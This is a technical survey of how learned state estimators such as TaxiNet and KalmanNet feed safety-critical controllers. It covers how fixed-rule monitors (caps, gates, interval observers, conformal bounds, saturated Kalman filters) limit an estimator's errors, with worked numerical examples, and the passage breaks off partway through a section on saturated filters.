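# Non-learned monitors that limit the influence of learned state estimators in safety-critical control

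## How a state estimate reaches the controller, and where a monitor can act

An automatic control system keeps a machine on course by measuring what the machine is doing and adjusting its steering, brakes or engines in response, often many times a second. Its sensors seldom measure exactly what the controller needs. For example, a camera produces pixels, but a steering controller needs distances and angles. Software called a state estimator uses the sensor readings to compute the machine's state, meaning the quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as position, speed and orientation. Engineers have long built model-based estimators, which they derive from equations describing the machine's motion and its sensors. They now also build learned estimators, which consist wholly or partly of trained neural networks.

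Learned estimators can extract a position from a photograph, a task for which equations are hard to write, but their errors come without a specification. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, note that the boundary between the conditions in which such perception works and those in which it fails is poorly understood, and that lighting and weather affect the output in complicated ways. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address this by trying to prove the whole system safe before it runs, a problem they regard as largely open for systems that steer by camera. Their method resolves over 80% of the possible states in a simulated emergency-braking task with colour images, but the result applies to a real vehicle only to the extent that their artificial camera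 resembles a real one.

A non-learned monitor is a component with fixed, human-specified rules that checks or limits another component while that component runs. It leaves the network unchanged and is meant to reduce the network's influence, which is the largest change in a safety-relevant quantity that an arbitrary output of the estimator or sensor can cause.

Manufacturers are already testing such estimators. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports that Airbus finished a three-year trial of AI-assisted ground operations after 500 hours on the tarmac. Airbus also presented a camera-based landing aid in 2026 that was still at the research stage, according to Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas*.

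### One cycle of the loop

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway centreline by camera. Boeing built it for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and researchers have used it as a test case ever since. In each cycle, a camera on the right wing takes an image. The estimator, a neural network, turns the image into two numbers: the cross-track error p, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. The controller turns those numbers into a steering angle. The actuator then turns the wheel, the aircraft moves, and the next image shows the runway from a slightly different place. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the controller as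 handwritten and only the estimator as learned.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and over a time step Δt the position p changes by vΔt sin θ, while the heading θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ. Here v is the speed and L, also 5, is the distance in metres between the front and back wheels.

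Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead, and the network estimates both values correctly. The controller outputs 1.48 degrees of left steering. With one image a second, the rate in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the aircraft has turned 1.48 degrees to the left by the next image but is still 2 m from the line. By the image after that, it is 13 cm closer. The controller receives only the network's estimates of p and θ, so it computes the steering angle in the same way when those estimates are wrong.

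### The Kalman filter

TaxiNet's network works from one image at a time, so it does not use the fact that an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s cannot have moved ten metres sideways in the past second. The Kalman filter, still the standard model-based estimator, does use such facts. Rudolf Kalman developed it in the late 1950s, and the Apollo programme used an extended version to track its spacecraft.

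In each cycle the filter predicts, compares and corrects. For a single quantity, say the cross-track position x, it carries two numbers forward: an estimate and a variance P, which expresses how far off the estimate is likely to be. The equation of motion turns the last estimate into a prediction x⁻. The variance changes with it, to P⁻ = a²P + Q, where a is the factor by which the equation multiplies the old position (here 1) and Q allows for gusts, bumps and whatever else the equation leaves out. Then a measurement z arrives, with noise of variance R. The difference between the measurement and the value the filter predicted for it, ν = z − x⁻, is the innovation. The filter adds a fraction of it to the prediction:

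new estimate = x⁻ + Kν, where K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

The fraction K is called the gain. It is close to 1 when the prediction is poor and the sensor is good, and close to 0 in the opposite case. The measurement adds information, so the update shrinks the variance to (1 − K)P⁻.

Suppose the filter predicts 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.6 m reads 2.0 m. The gain is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward the reading, to 1.2 m, and its standard deviation falls to 0.27 m.

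When the state has several components, P becomes a covariance matrix, which also records how errors in different components are correlated. The covariance is the filter's own measure of its uncertainty, calculated from its equations and the assumed values of Q and R without using the true error. In the scalar filter above, P doesn't depend on the measurement either. If the sensor had read 51 m, the estimate would have jumped by 10 m, but the standard deviation would still have fallen to 0.27 m.

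If the motion and the sensor are linear and the noise is Gaussian with known variances, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter, and the filter's covariance is correct. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024) stress in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* that accuracy and reliability both drop considerably when the model is wrong. In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) tracked road users in recorded city traffic and counted how often the position error lay within the 90% range that the filter's covariance implied. A correct covariance would give about 90%. An unscented Kalman filter, a common variant for nonlinear motion, gave 37%, and their learned filter gave 60%. They had not tuned the conventional filter intensively, which probably accounts for part of the gap. But someone always has to choose the noise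 covariances Q and R, and these have not yet been tuned when the filter enters a new environment.

### Three places for a network

Designers can put learning in front of a filter, inside it or alongside it.

TaxiNet uses a network to map an image to a state. The version in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has around 100 layers and more than two million parameters, while the one in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers* has three small hidden layers and reads an image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's output can go straight to the controller, or a Kalman filter can treat it as one more measurement. Shlezinger and colleagues note that the filter then keeps its readable internal quantities and its covariance. The filter also needs a value of R for the network, which designers can estimate from the network's errors on validation images. That value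 reflects the conditions in those images, so it may be far too small in fog.

A network can instead supply the gain. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the filter's cycle of prediction and correction but replaces the formula for K with a recurrent network, one with an internal memory. The designer no longer needs to know Q and R. The basic method computes no covariance, although Shlezinger and colleagues show that one can recover it in some cases. Latent-KalmanNet, one of several descendants listed in *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026), combines the designs by putting an image-reading network ahead of a learned gain.

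The most conservative option is a network that corrects a conventional filter. *Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the prediction step unchanged and uses a network to adjust the assumed measurement noise and the assumed statistical link between state and measurement, two of the quantities that go into the gain. The resulting covariance is mathematically valid whatever the network outputs, so a later test on the innovation still has a defined scale, though the covariance can be inaccurate. What can be proved about an estimator depends heavily on which of these designs it follows.

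Some systems produce no separate state estimate. In the small taxiing network, the last layer and the steering law are both linear, so its designers merged the steering law into the network, which now maps an image directly to a rudder command. This removed the position estimate in metres, the only signal that an outside component could have compared with another source.

### Why the loop makes errors worse

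A pilot may distrust a wrong number on a display, and the aircraft's position does not depend on that number. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) makes the same distinction for machine vision in general. An error in a passive system may affect only the current output, whereas a system that acts on its perception carries the error into its next action and into the evidence it gathers afterwards.

In the taxiing equations, if the aircraft starts on the centreline and the network's position estimate is 2 m too far to the right in every image, the controller steers left to remove an offset that does not exist. With one image a second, the aircraft is more than 1.5 m off the line after nine seconds, which breaks Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, and it finally settles 2 m to the left. Meanwhile the estimated error shrinks from 2 m to zero, as it would if the controller were correcting a real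 offset.

The harm a perception error does depends on where it drives the machine. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, note that an error that is harmless for a stationary robot can be catastrophic for a fast drone. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimator's error as an external disturbance on the control loop, like wind, and ask what the worst sequence of errors within a given bound could do. That bound is difficult to find for a learned estimator.

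Fremont and colleagues measured the effect by running TaxiNet in a flight simulator more than 4,000 times for 30 seconds each, from varied starting positions, in varied weather and at varied times of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It managed this in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. One cause of failure was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture on clear afternoons. When the researchers reran the failures they had found with the true position and heading in place of the network's output, every run met the requirement, which showed that the estimates, not the controller, were at fault. With the better of two versions retrained on a broad new set of images, the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but it still missed the requirement in 17% and still failed where a second runway crosses the first.

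### Four places for a monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces runtime monitors to fault-tolerant systems engineering and observes that separate research communities have produced their own methods, each covering part of the risk. A simple way to arrange these methods is to follow the signal around the control loop.

A monitor can limit each correction to the estimate. In the scalar example, a reading of 51 m moved the estimate by 10 m. If the monitor caps each correction at 0.3 m, no single reading can move the estimate further than that, and the cap works without having to detect whether the reading is wrong. It does little against a sensor that errs in the same direction every cycle, because ten capped corrections can still add up to 3 m.

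Detecting persistent errors requires checking the estimate against other evidence, such as satellite positioning, wheel speeds or a second camera. In the example of the 2 m offset, only a separate source of position can reveal the error. A filter that compared the network's output with the equations of motion would miss it, because an aircraft 2 m to the left of the line moves just as an aircraft on the line does.

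A monitor can also act later, on the control action instead of the estimate. The crudest way to do this is to set a fixed limit on the action. In the simulations of *GUARDIAN* (2026), the taxiing aircraft can steer at most 12 degrees either way, so acting on one wrong estimate for a tenth of a second turns it by little more than a degree. But an aircraft that keeps steering at 12 degrees leaves a runway with 10 m on either side of the centreline in about four and a half seconds. A safety filter, the subject of *GUARDIAN*, instead changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the machine in a safe set of states. This depends on knowing roughly where the machine is, but the estimate may be wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that a standard method for computing safe sets assumes the controller has perfect state information.

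The last place a monitor can act is the choice of which controller runs the machine. A monitor can disconnect the main controller and switch to a simpler, trusted fallback, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for a simulated taxiing aircraft. This works only while the fallback can still bring the machine to safety. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a halt from most positions on a runway, which an aircraft about to touch down cannot do.

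### What "non-learned" excludes

In Chakraborty and colleagues' system, the monitor that triggers the fallback is a trained classifier that examines each camera image for signs of a coming failure. Miao and colleagues also use a neural network at runtime. It works out which true states could lie behind a given camera estimate, and the system then steers for the riskiest of them. Of 45 simulated driving scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, this correction prevented the violation in 33. Both methods are useful, and a trained monitor may pick up warning signs, such as a shadow, that nobody would think to write a rule for. But neither is a non-learned monitor, and with a trained monitor, as with the estimator, we still need to know when errors occur and how large they can be.

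A monitor can be non-learned even if an engineer set its threshold by studying a thousand hours of recorded data. It counts as non-learned because a person chose the form of the rule and can work out what it does for every possible input. For example, a few lines of algebra prove that a cap of 0.3 m holds for any reading.

A rule that is easy to analyse can still be wrong. Suppose the filter in the earlier example predicts 1.0 m, but the aircraft has skidded and is really 4.0 m from the line. An accurate sensor reading of 4.0 m gives an innovation of 3 m, about four and a half times the standard deviation of 0.67 m that the filter's figures imply. A gate is a test that discards any measurement whose innovation exceeds a threshold, commonly set at three standard deviations. At that setting, it would discard the accurate reading. The gate would be working as designed, but the controller would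 keep steering by the wrong position.

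## What can be proved about model-based and learned estimators

A guarantee on an estimator's error consists of a bound and the conditions under which it holds. The Kalman filter's conditions are strict but explicit. Motion and sensors must be linear, and the noise variances must be known. If the noise also averages zero and is independent from one cycle to the next, the filter's covariance is correct even when the noise is not Gaussian. As Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025) note in *Recursive KalmanNet*, the filter is then still the best linear estimator, although a nonlinear one may be more accurate.

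Under two further conditions the error is also stable, meaning that old errors die away. The measurements must reveal, at once or over time, every part of the state that would otherwise drift, and Q must allow for some noise in those parts. In the scalar filter of the previous section with Q set to 0.018, each update shrinks the variance from 0.09 to 0.072, the next prediction adds 0.018 back, and the gain stays at 0.2. Every update therefore keeps 80% of the previous error. The 10 m jump that followed the false reading of 51 m falls to about 1.1 m after ten good readings and to 12 cm after twenty. With Q set to zero, the gain would shrink towards zero as readings accumulated, and new readings would eventually have almost no effect on the estimate.

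For linear systems, engineers can design the estimator and the controller independently. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) applies this result, known as the separation principle, to the Kalman filter. *State Estimation* (2026) derives the stability condition for the Luenberger observer, a simpler estimator with a fixed gain. The whole loop is stable exactly when the controller would be stable with perfect information and the estimation error is stable by itself. The two can be treated separately because the error evolves in the same way wherever the machine goes. TaxiNet's errors, however, were worse where a second runway crosses the first, so its errors depend on the steering as well as influencing it.

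### When the model is wrong

Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the aircraft 10 cm to the right in every cycle, and the equation of motion omits it. Each prediction adds 10 cm to the error and each update removes a fifth of the total, so the error settles at 40 cm. The error is stable, but the filter's covariance no longer describes it, because the reported standard deviation is still 27 cm.

Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, explain why a filter with a wrong model is generally overconfident. The innovation contains a systematic part that the gain ignores, while the covariance keeps shrinking by the usual amount. In one of their simulations, an unscented Kalman filter was far too confident even though its noise covariances were exactly right and only its motion parameters were off, by 20% and 11%.

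In another test, on recordings of 11 drone flights, the region that should have contained the filter's true state 95% of the time contained it 2.8% of the time. The test was harsh because the filter received no position measurements, and its velocity readings came from the same inertial sensor that drove its predictions, so the two sources of error were not independent. But assumptions are easy to break in practice, and the filter's covariance did not show that anything was wrong.

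### Interval observers

An interval observer carries a lower and an upper bound on the state instead of an estimate and a variance. Its designer doesn't need to know how the noise is distributed, only how large it can get. For the cross-track position, let z be the sensor reading, V the largest possible sensor error and W the furthest that gusts can move the aircraft in one cycle. With a gain L between 0 and 1, the bounds for the next cycle are

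new upper bound = (1 − L) × old upper bound + L(z + V) + W

new lower bound = (1 − L) × old lower bound + L(z − V) − W

Say the aircraft is somewhere between 1 m left and 3 m right of the centreline, so the bounds are −1 and 3. The sensor reads 1.2 m, V is 0.6 m, W is 0.1 m and L is 0.5. The new upper bound is 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.5 m, and the new lower bound is −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.3 m. The interval has narrowed from 4 m to 2.8 m, and over further cycles it settles at 1.6 m. (Setting L to 1, which discards the old bounds, would do slightly better here. Carrying bounds forward pays off when the sensor measures only part of the state.)

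If the assumptions hold, the true position lies inside the interval, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. With L at zero, it would stay correct but grow by 20 cm every cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* and impose a separate condition that keeps the width finite.

A false reading of 51 m would move the interval to between 24.6 m and 27.4 m, which excludes the true value. However, the old bounds allow only readings between −1.6 m and 3.6 m. A reading outside that range proves one of the assumptions has failed, and the observer can raise an alarm before using the reading.

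*Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) extends the method to systems that contain a neural network by running two altered copies of the network. One copy computes the largest value each neuron could take, and the other computes the smallest. Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 times one input to −2 times another, where the first input lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The upper copy combines the positive weight with the highest first input and the negative weight with the lowest second input, which gives 1. The lower copy does the reverse and gives −1.5. The neuron then passes its sum through a function that never decreases, so the upper bound never falls below the lower one in any layer.

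Lan tested the observer on a simulated car with a neural cruise controller. The car received the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio, and Lan added constant errors to these signals. The observer detected position errors of 5 cm and more. It detected speed errors of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s but missed one of 0.09 m/s. It missed every acceleration error, even one of 3 m/s², because its interval for acceleration already covered every acceleration the vehicle could reach. In a separate run, the car braked whenever the lower bound on the gap fell to 5 m, which prevented a collision that occurred without this rule.

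The proof needs two gain matrices without negative entries, but the optimisation that computes them doesn't enforce this. The gains Lan reports do have negative entries, which cancel the allowance for sensor noise. The published guarantee therefore does not cover these gains, although the intervals still contained the true state in simulation, where the noise was tiny.

In both papers, the network controls the machine or models its motion, and the sensor readings follow a known equation. Neither paper covers a network that reads images. An engineer could feed TaxiNet's output to an interval observer as the reading z, but would then have to supply V, the largest error TaxiNet can make, which is unknown.

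### Why a learned gain comes without a covariance

In each cycle, a recurrent network computes KalmanNet's gain from four differences: the change from the previous measurement, the innovation, the latest change in the estimate, and the size of the last correction. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between the filter's estimate and the true state, so it does not require the correct gain to be known.

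The ordinary filter computes its covariances to obtain the gain, so a filter that gets its gain another way doesn't need them. The gain alone doesn't determine them either. In the scalar example, a gain of 0.2 came from standard deviations of 0.3 m for the prediction and 0.6 m for the sensor, but standard deviations of 3 m and 6 m give the same gain. An innovation of 3 m is four and a half standard deviations in the first case and less than half of one in the second, so without the covariances a gate has no scale for measuring the innovation. Ko and Shafieezadeh point out that the known method for recovering the covariance fails whenever there are fewer measurements than state components, which is common.

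Several successors therefore learn a covariance too. Falcon and colleagues' Recursive KalmanNet computes one part of it from the equation of motion, and a second network supplies the part that depends on the noise. Training penalises a covariance that is too small for the observed errors or needlessly large. The result is always a mathematically valid covariance, but whether it matches the real errors has to be tested.

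### Accuracy on recorded and simulated data

Mehrfard and colleagues built AM-KNet, an adaptive successor to KalmanNet, because the original had done worse than conventional filters on real automotive radar. AM-KNet has separate modules for each kind of sensor and adjusts to the type of road user it is tracking. On 4,810 tracks from Boston and Singapore that it had not seen in training, its average position error was 2.13 m along the direction of travel and 0.73 m sideways, compared with 4.35 m and 1.95 m for the unscented Kalman filter. Both filters had median errors of 0.26 m and 0.20 m in those directions. The learned filter was therefore no more accurate on a typical measurement, and its whole advantage came from fewer or smaller gross errors. That would matter a great deal for safety, though better tuning might also have removed some of the conventional filter's gross errors. On a second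 dataset, from Delft, AM-KNet again had lower position errors, but the conventional filter had a lower error in sideways speed, 0.34 m/s against 0.57 m/s.

Ko and Shafieezadeh found the opposite pattern in a simulation of a radar tracking a turning target. One reading in ten contained glint, a spurious return that shifted the measured range by roughly 100 m and the bearing by several degrees. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres for readings without and with glint.

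| Estimator | Ordinary readings | Readings with glint |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone | 51.8 | 354.7 |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 89.5 | 114.6 |
| KalmanNet | 52.8 | 355.0 |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74.2 | 92.9 |

KalmanNet had learned to follow the radar almost exactly, so it was the best filter on good readings but useless on bad ones, even though its simulated training data also contained glint. Ko and Shafieezadeh's filter, Unscented KalmanNet, starts from the conventional gain and noise covariances, and its networks can change them only within fixed limits. It also keeps an explicit covariance. On recorded drone flights held out from training, its 95% region contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

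Papers on other recent hybrids also report gains in accuracy. *EM-KalmanNet* (2026) was more accurate than every competing method that lacked the true noise statistics, under several kinds of heavy-tailed and skewed noise. In Diker and Klein's *Neural Aided Adaptive Innovation-Based Invariant Kalman Filter* (2026), a network helps set only the process noise Q, and the filter still computes its gain and covariance by formula. This filter had the lowest position error of the methods compared on recordings from an underwater vehicle.

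### Outside the training conditions

Falcon and colleagues tested what happens when the noise changes in a way that training did not include. In their simulation, a sensor's noise suddenly grew fivefold. They trained one version of Recursive KalmanNet on sequences with this jump and two versions on sequences with constant noise, at one of two levels. For comparison, they ran a Kalman filter that was given the true noise level throughout and another that used a fixed, wrong level.

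Before the jump, all three learned filters were as accurate as the fully informed one. Five steps after it, the mean squared error of the two versions that had never seen a jump was about 3.5 times that of the informed filter, compared with about three times for the mistuned Kalman filter. The squared errors of these two versions were also 40% to 65% larger than their covariances implied, against 25% for the mistuned filter. The two learned versions' gains later settled near the best values, and Falcon and colleagues conclude that the method generalises well in accuracy but that its covariance is not always representative. Their covariances were already wrong before the jump, because these two versions had learned only covariances like those in their training data. One version's squared errors were then 30% smaller than its covariance implied, and the other's were 60% larger. A monitor that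 scales its threshold by such a covariance may therefore be too lax or too strict.

A learned filter can outperform a Kalman filter in unfamiliar conditions. In *Motion Estimation for Multi-Object Tracking using KalmanNet with Semantic-Independent Encoding* (2025), the noise setting differed between training and testing by up to a factor of eight, and every learned filter still beat a Kalman filter with the same mismatch. However, engineers have no theorem for predicting which new conditions a learned filter will handle well.

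### Conformal error bounds

Conformal calibration puts a statistical bound on the error of any estimator, including a neural network that takes images as input, and requires no knowledge of how the estimator works. An engineer runs the network on, say, 99 images that it did not train on and for which the aircraft's true position is known, then sorts the errors by size. The 95th smallest error is the bound. If it is 0.8 m and the network later estimates a position of 0.3 m, the engineer can claim with 95% probability that the aircraft is between −0.5 m and 1.1 m.

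If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound. This is true however the network works and however its errors are distributed. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new images would not change their joint probability.

The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 4% of images show a crossing runway, the bound could fail on every one of them and still hold 95% of the time overall. The guarantee also applies to each image separately rather than to a whole run. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way for aircraft taxiing, with a set of possible states for each observation. At 95% and one image a second, the set would miss the true state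 one or two times in a 30-second run, on average.

The larger difficulty is that images from a moving aircraft are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) acknowledge this in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*. In their simulations of six systems, the bounds still held about as often on sequential data as they should have. This is encouraging but was observed only in those six systems. A TaxiNet bound calibrated in the morning would not be guaranteed to hold in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow enters the picture.

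A controller can also invalidate the bound by using it. If the controller steers more cautiously because of the bound, the aircraft visits different positions and the camera takes different images from those in the calibration set. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) shows that this shift removes the safety guarantee from controllers that rely on conformal bounds for a learned model of motion. It proposes changing the controller in small steps, with a bound that allows for a limited shift in the data at each step. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead calibrates separately for each region of the input space, assuming that the errors within a small region stay much the same. Both methods protect against a shift caused by the controller, but not against fog, which can change the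 errors at every position on the runway.

### Evidence from closed-loop tests

Engineers often describe learned estimators as more accurate than model-based ones but harder to assure. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from recorded or pre-generated data, in which the estimate has no effect on what the machine does next. Closed-loop comparisons are rare. Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet in closed loop but did not compare it with a model-based estimator.

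*Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) provides one such comparison in a small simulation that began as a course project. A two-wheeled robot follows a figure of eight using biased wheel and gyroscope readings and occasional sightings of landmarks. Under normal sensing, the robot's root-mean-square distance from its path was 21 cm with an extended Kalman filter and 16 cm with a recurrent network that corrected the filter's output. It was 69 cm when the same kind of network corrected only the wheel and gyroscope readings, without a Kalman filter, and 14% of those runs diverged.

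The combined design was not always better, since the plain Kalman filter could beat the versions with a network in the longest periods without landmarks. Training on longer outages helped one network but raised another's tracking error in the longest outage from 34 cm to 82 cm.

Accuracy on recorded data was a good but imperfect guide to these results. The estimator with the smallest position error on a recording was also the best one for control in 19 of 24 sensing conditions, but in only 6 with a different controller. Raghavan and Singh also fed the controller artificial errors, all with an average size of 30 cm. Rapidly alternating errors put the robot 25 cm off its path, while a lasting displacement put it 64 cm off.

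The claim about accuracy holds for some designs and conditions, most clearly for networks that correct a working Kalman filter. The claim about assurance needs qualifying, because a Kalman filter whose 95% region contains the truth 2.8% of the time offers less assurance than a learned filter that an engineer has tested and found nearly right, at least while conditions stay as they were in the test. The Kalman filter does, however, offer a calculation that an engineer can repeat for any input. At a gain of 0.2, a one-metre error in a reading moves the estimate by 20 cm in any weather, whereas with a learned gain the shift depends on the network's recent inputs.

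## Limiting how far a bad input can move the estimate

A Kalman filter's correction grows in proportion to the innovation, so even one badly outlying reading can ruin the estimate, as *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out. The remedy is to make the correction level off for large innovations.

A sensor's influence can be defined by comparing two runs of the same machine that start in the same state and meet the same gusts and sensor noise. In one run the filter receives the sensor's ordinary readings, and in the other, arbitrary values replace those readings for N cycles. The sensor's influence over N cycles is the largest difference that any replacement values can cause between the two runs in some quantity that matters for safety. Influence is bounded if this difference is finite. A claim of bounded influence is therefore incomplete without the quantity and the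 number of cycles. Many published theorems concern the effect of a single reading on the estimate, but an aircraft's safety depends on its true position over a whole landing.

An estimate can have a large error even when the sensor's influence on it is bounded. A filter with a gain of zero does not use its sensor, so its estimate may drift any distance from the truth. A cap also shortens the correction from a false reading of 51 m in the same way as the correction from an accurate reading after a skid, and it raises no alarm in either case. Whether the machine stays safe depends on how much room it has. A 4 m shift is tolerable with 10 m of runway on either side but disastrous with 3 m.

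### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that in each cycle a machine's state x changes according to

next x = ax + u

where u is the control action, which the filter also receives. If a is below 1, a disturbance dies away, as the speed of a coasting car does. If a is exactly 1, it persists, like an aircraft's distance from the centreline. If a is above 1, it grows, like the tilt of a pole balanced on end.

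The filter predicts x with the same equation. It then limits the innovation to between -c and c, with c = 1, and adds K = 0.5 times the result to the prediction. The example assumes no noise and a correct initial estimate, so any error comes from the fault. The fault pushes the innovation up to the cap in every cycle.

Each correction then adds Kc = 0.5 to the error, and each prediction multiplies the total by a. With a = 0.9, the prediction error e settles where one cycle leaves it unchanged:

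e = a(e + Kc), so e = aKc/(1 − a) = 0.45/0.1 = 4.5

The corrected estimate is off by another 0.5, or 5.0 in all. The error gets there gradually and stands at 3.3 after ten corrections. No other sequence of readings can do worse, because no correction can exceed 0.5. (With noise, the ordinary readings might have pushed the other way, so the difference between the two runs could be up to twice as large.)

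If a controller subtracts 0.4 times the corrected estimate from the state in each cycle, the true state settles where x = 0.9x − 0.4(x + 5.0), which gives x = −4.0. The estimate there is 1.0, and a sensor reading of only 1.5 can hold the machine in that state. An operator would see nothing odd in these numbers. If the controller subtracts 0.1 times the estimate instead, the fault moves the state by only 2.5, so the fault's effect on the machine depends on the controller as well as the filter.

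With a = 1, the error does not decay. It grows by 0.5 per cycle without limit, and the controller drives the machine away in the opposite direction at the same rate. The influence over N cycles is at most 0.5N, but no single bound holds for all N.

The cap also has a cost when the sensor is accurate. Take a = 1.05 and suppose that something has thrown the prediction off by more than 1. The correction removes 0.5 of the error and the next prediction multiplies the rest by 1.05. The error shrinks only if it is below

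aKc/(a − 1) = 0.525/0.05 = 10.5

When the error exceeds 10.5, it grows faster than capped corrections can reduce it, even if every reading is correct. A fault that shifts the estimate by the maximum allowed amount each cycle pushes the error past 10.5 in 15 cycles, and repairing the sensor after that does not stop the error from growing.

| a | Worst shift of the corrected estimate in a lasting fault | Cycles to cut a prediction error of 11 to 1 or less, accurate sensor, with cap | The same without cap |
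|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | No limit, 0.5 per cycle | 20 | 4 |
| 1.05 | No limit, accelerating | Never | 4 |

Alessandri and Zaccarian (2018), in *Stubborn State Observers for Linear Time-invariant Systems*, conclude that a constant cap fails for any machine with a growing component of this kind. It fails even if the controller keeps the machine steady, because the filter's prediction includes the control action, so the action cancels out of the error.

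### Why a filter that recovers can also be misled

With a = 1, consider a filter that predicts a position of 0 and receives a reading of 3. The machine may be at 0 with a sensor that reads 3 too high, or it may have skidded to 3 with an accurate sensor. The filter's estimates must be the same in both cases, because the readings and the controller's actions stay the same for as long as the offset lasts. If the estimate moves to 3, it is correct after the skid but wrong by 3 if the sensor is at fault.

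Any filter that recovers from a real displacement of 3 will also acquire an error of 3 from a sensor with that offset, whether it uses a cap, a weighting rule or a learned gain. A designer can decide how quickly the filter follows an apparent jump, or how large a jump it will follow, but distinguishing the two cases requires further information.

When a is below 1, the machine itself provides some of that information, because a real displacement would fade, but this helps only a little. In the example with a = 0.9, a constant sensor offset still produces a final error of about 91% of the offset, and the cap does not change this error for any offset up to 5.5.

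In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) extend the calculation to linear systems with several state components and persistent disturbances. Their attacker can set the innovation to anything below an alarm threshold, so the threshold acts as the cap. They prove that the error stays bounded only if it would die away without measurements, which in the scalar case means that a is below 1. In their example with two state components, the error bound is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. About 14.4 of the 19.37 comes from the attacker, and the other 5.0 from ordinary disturbances that the filter could have corrected with real measurements.

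Stafström and colleagues had set the threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms. They prove that with this setting, the bound under attack can never be lower than the normal one. Lowering the threshold reduces the attacker's share proportionally. In simulations of 1,000 randomly generated systems, they could often lower the threshold by a quarter without causing many more false alarms. They also tried smaller gains, which reduced the bound under attack but usually raised the normal one.

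### Fixed caps and weights

Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, address both false readings and real shocks to the machine. Their filter makes its correction in a few passes. Starting from the prediction x⁻, each pass replaces the current estimate x̂ with

x̂ + K × cap(z − x̂) + (1 − K) × cap(x⁻ − x̂)

The first capped term pulls the estimate toward the reading z, and the second pulls it back toward the prediction. The designer expresses each term's cap in standard deviations of the sensor noise or of the prediction. If neither cap is active, the second pass changes nothing and the result matches that of an ordinary Kalman filter. After a skid, the prediction is wrong, and the second cap limits how strongly it pulls the estimate.

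In the Kalman filter from the first section, a false reading of 51 m moved the estimate by 10 m. With caps of 1.8 sensor deviations and 0.1 prediction deviations, which Yang and Boyd used in one of their tests, the same reading moves it by 0.22 m in one pass and 0.41 m in two. The second pass nearly doubles the influence of a bad reading but lets the filter respond faster to a real shock. The filter also computes its covariance by the ordinary formula, so its reported standard deviation falls from 0.30 m to 0.27 m as if the reading had been good. This matters to any later component that relies on the reported standard deviation.

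Yang and Boyd simulated a vehicle whose sensors measure its position but not its speed. At each step, the measurement noise had a 10% chance of having 100 times its usual variance, and the force on the vehicle had a separate 10% chance of having ten times its usual variance. A second test, on three linked chemical reactors, followed the same pattern. The table gives root-mean-square errors over all state components for one 1,000-step run of each system.

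| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| Saturated filter, one pass | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Saturated filter, two passes | 3.19 | 1.25 |

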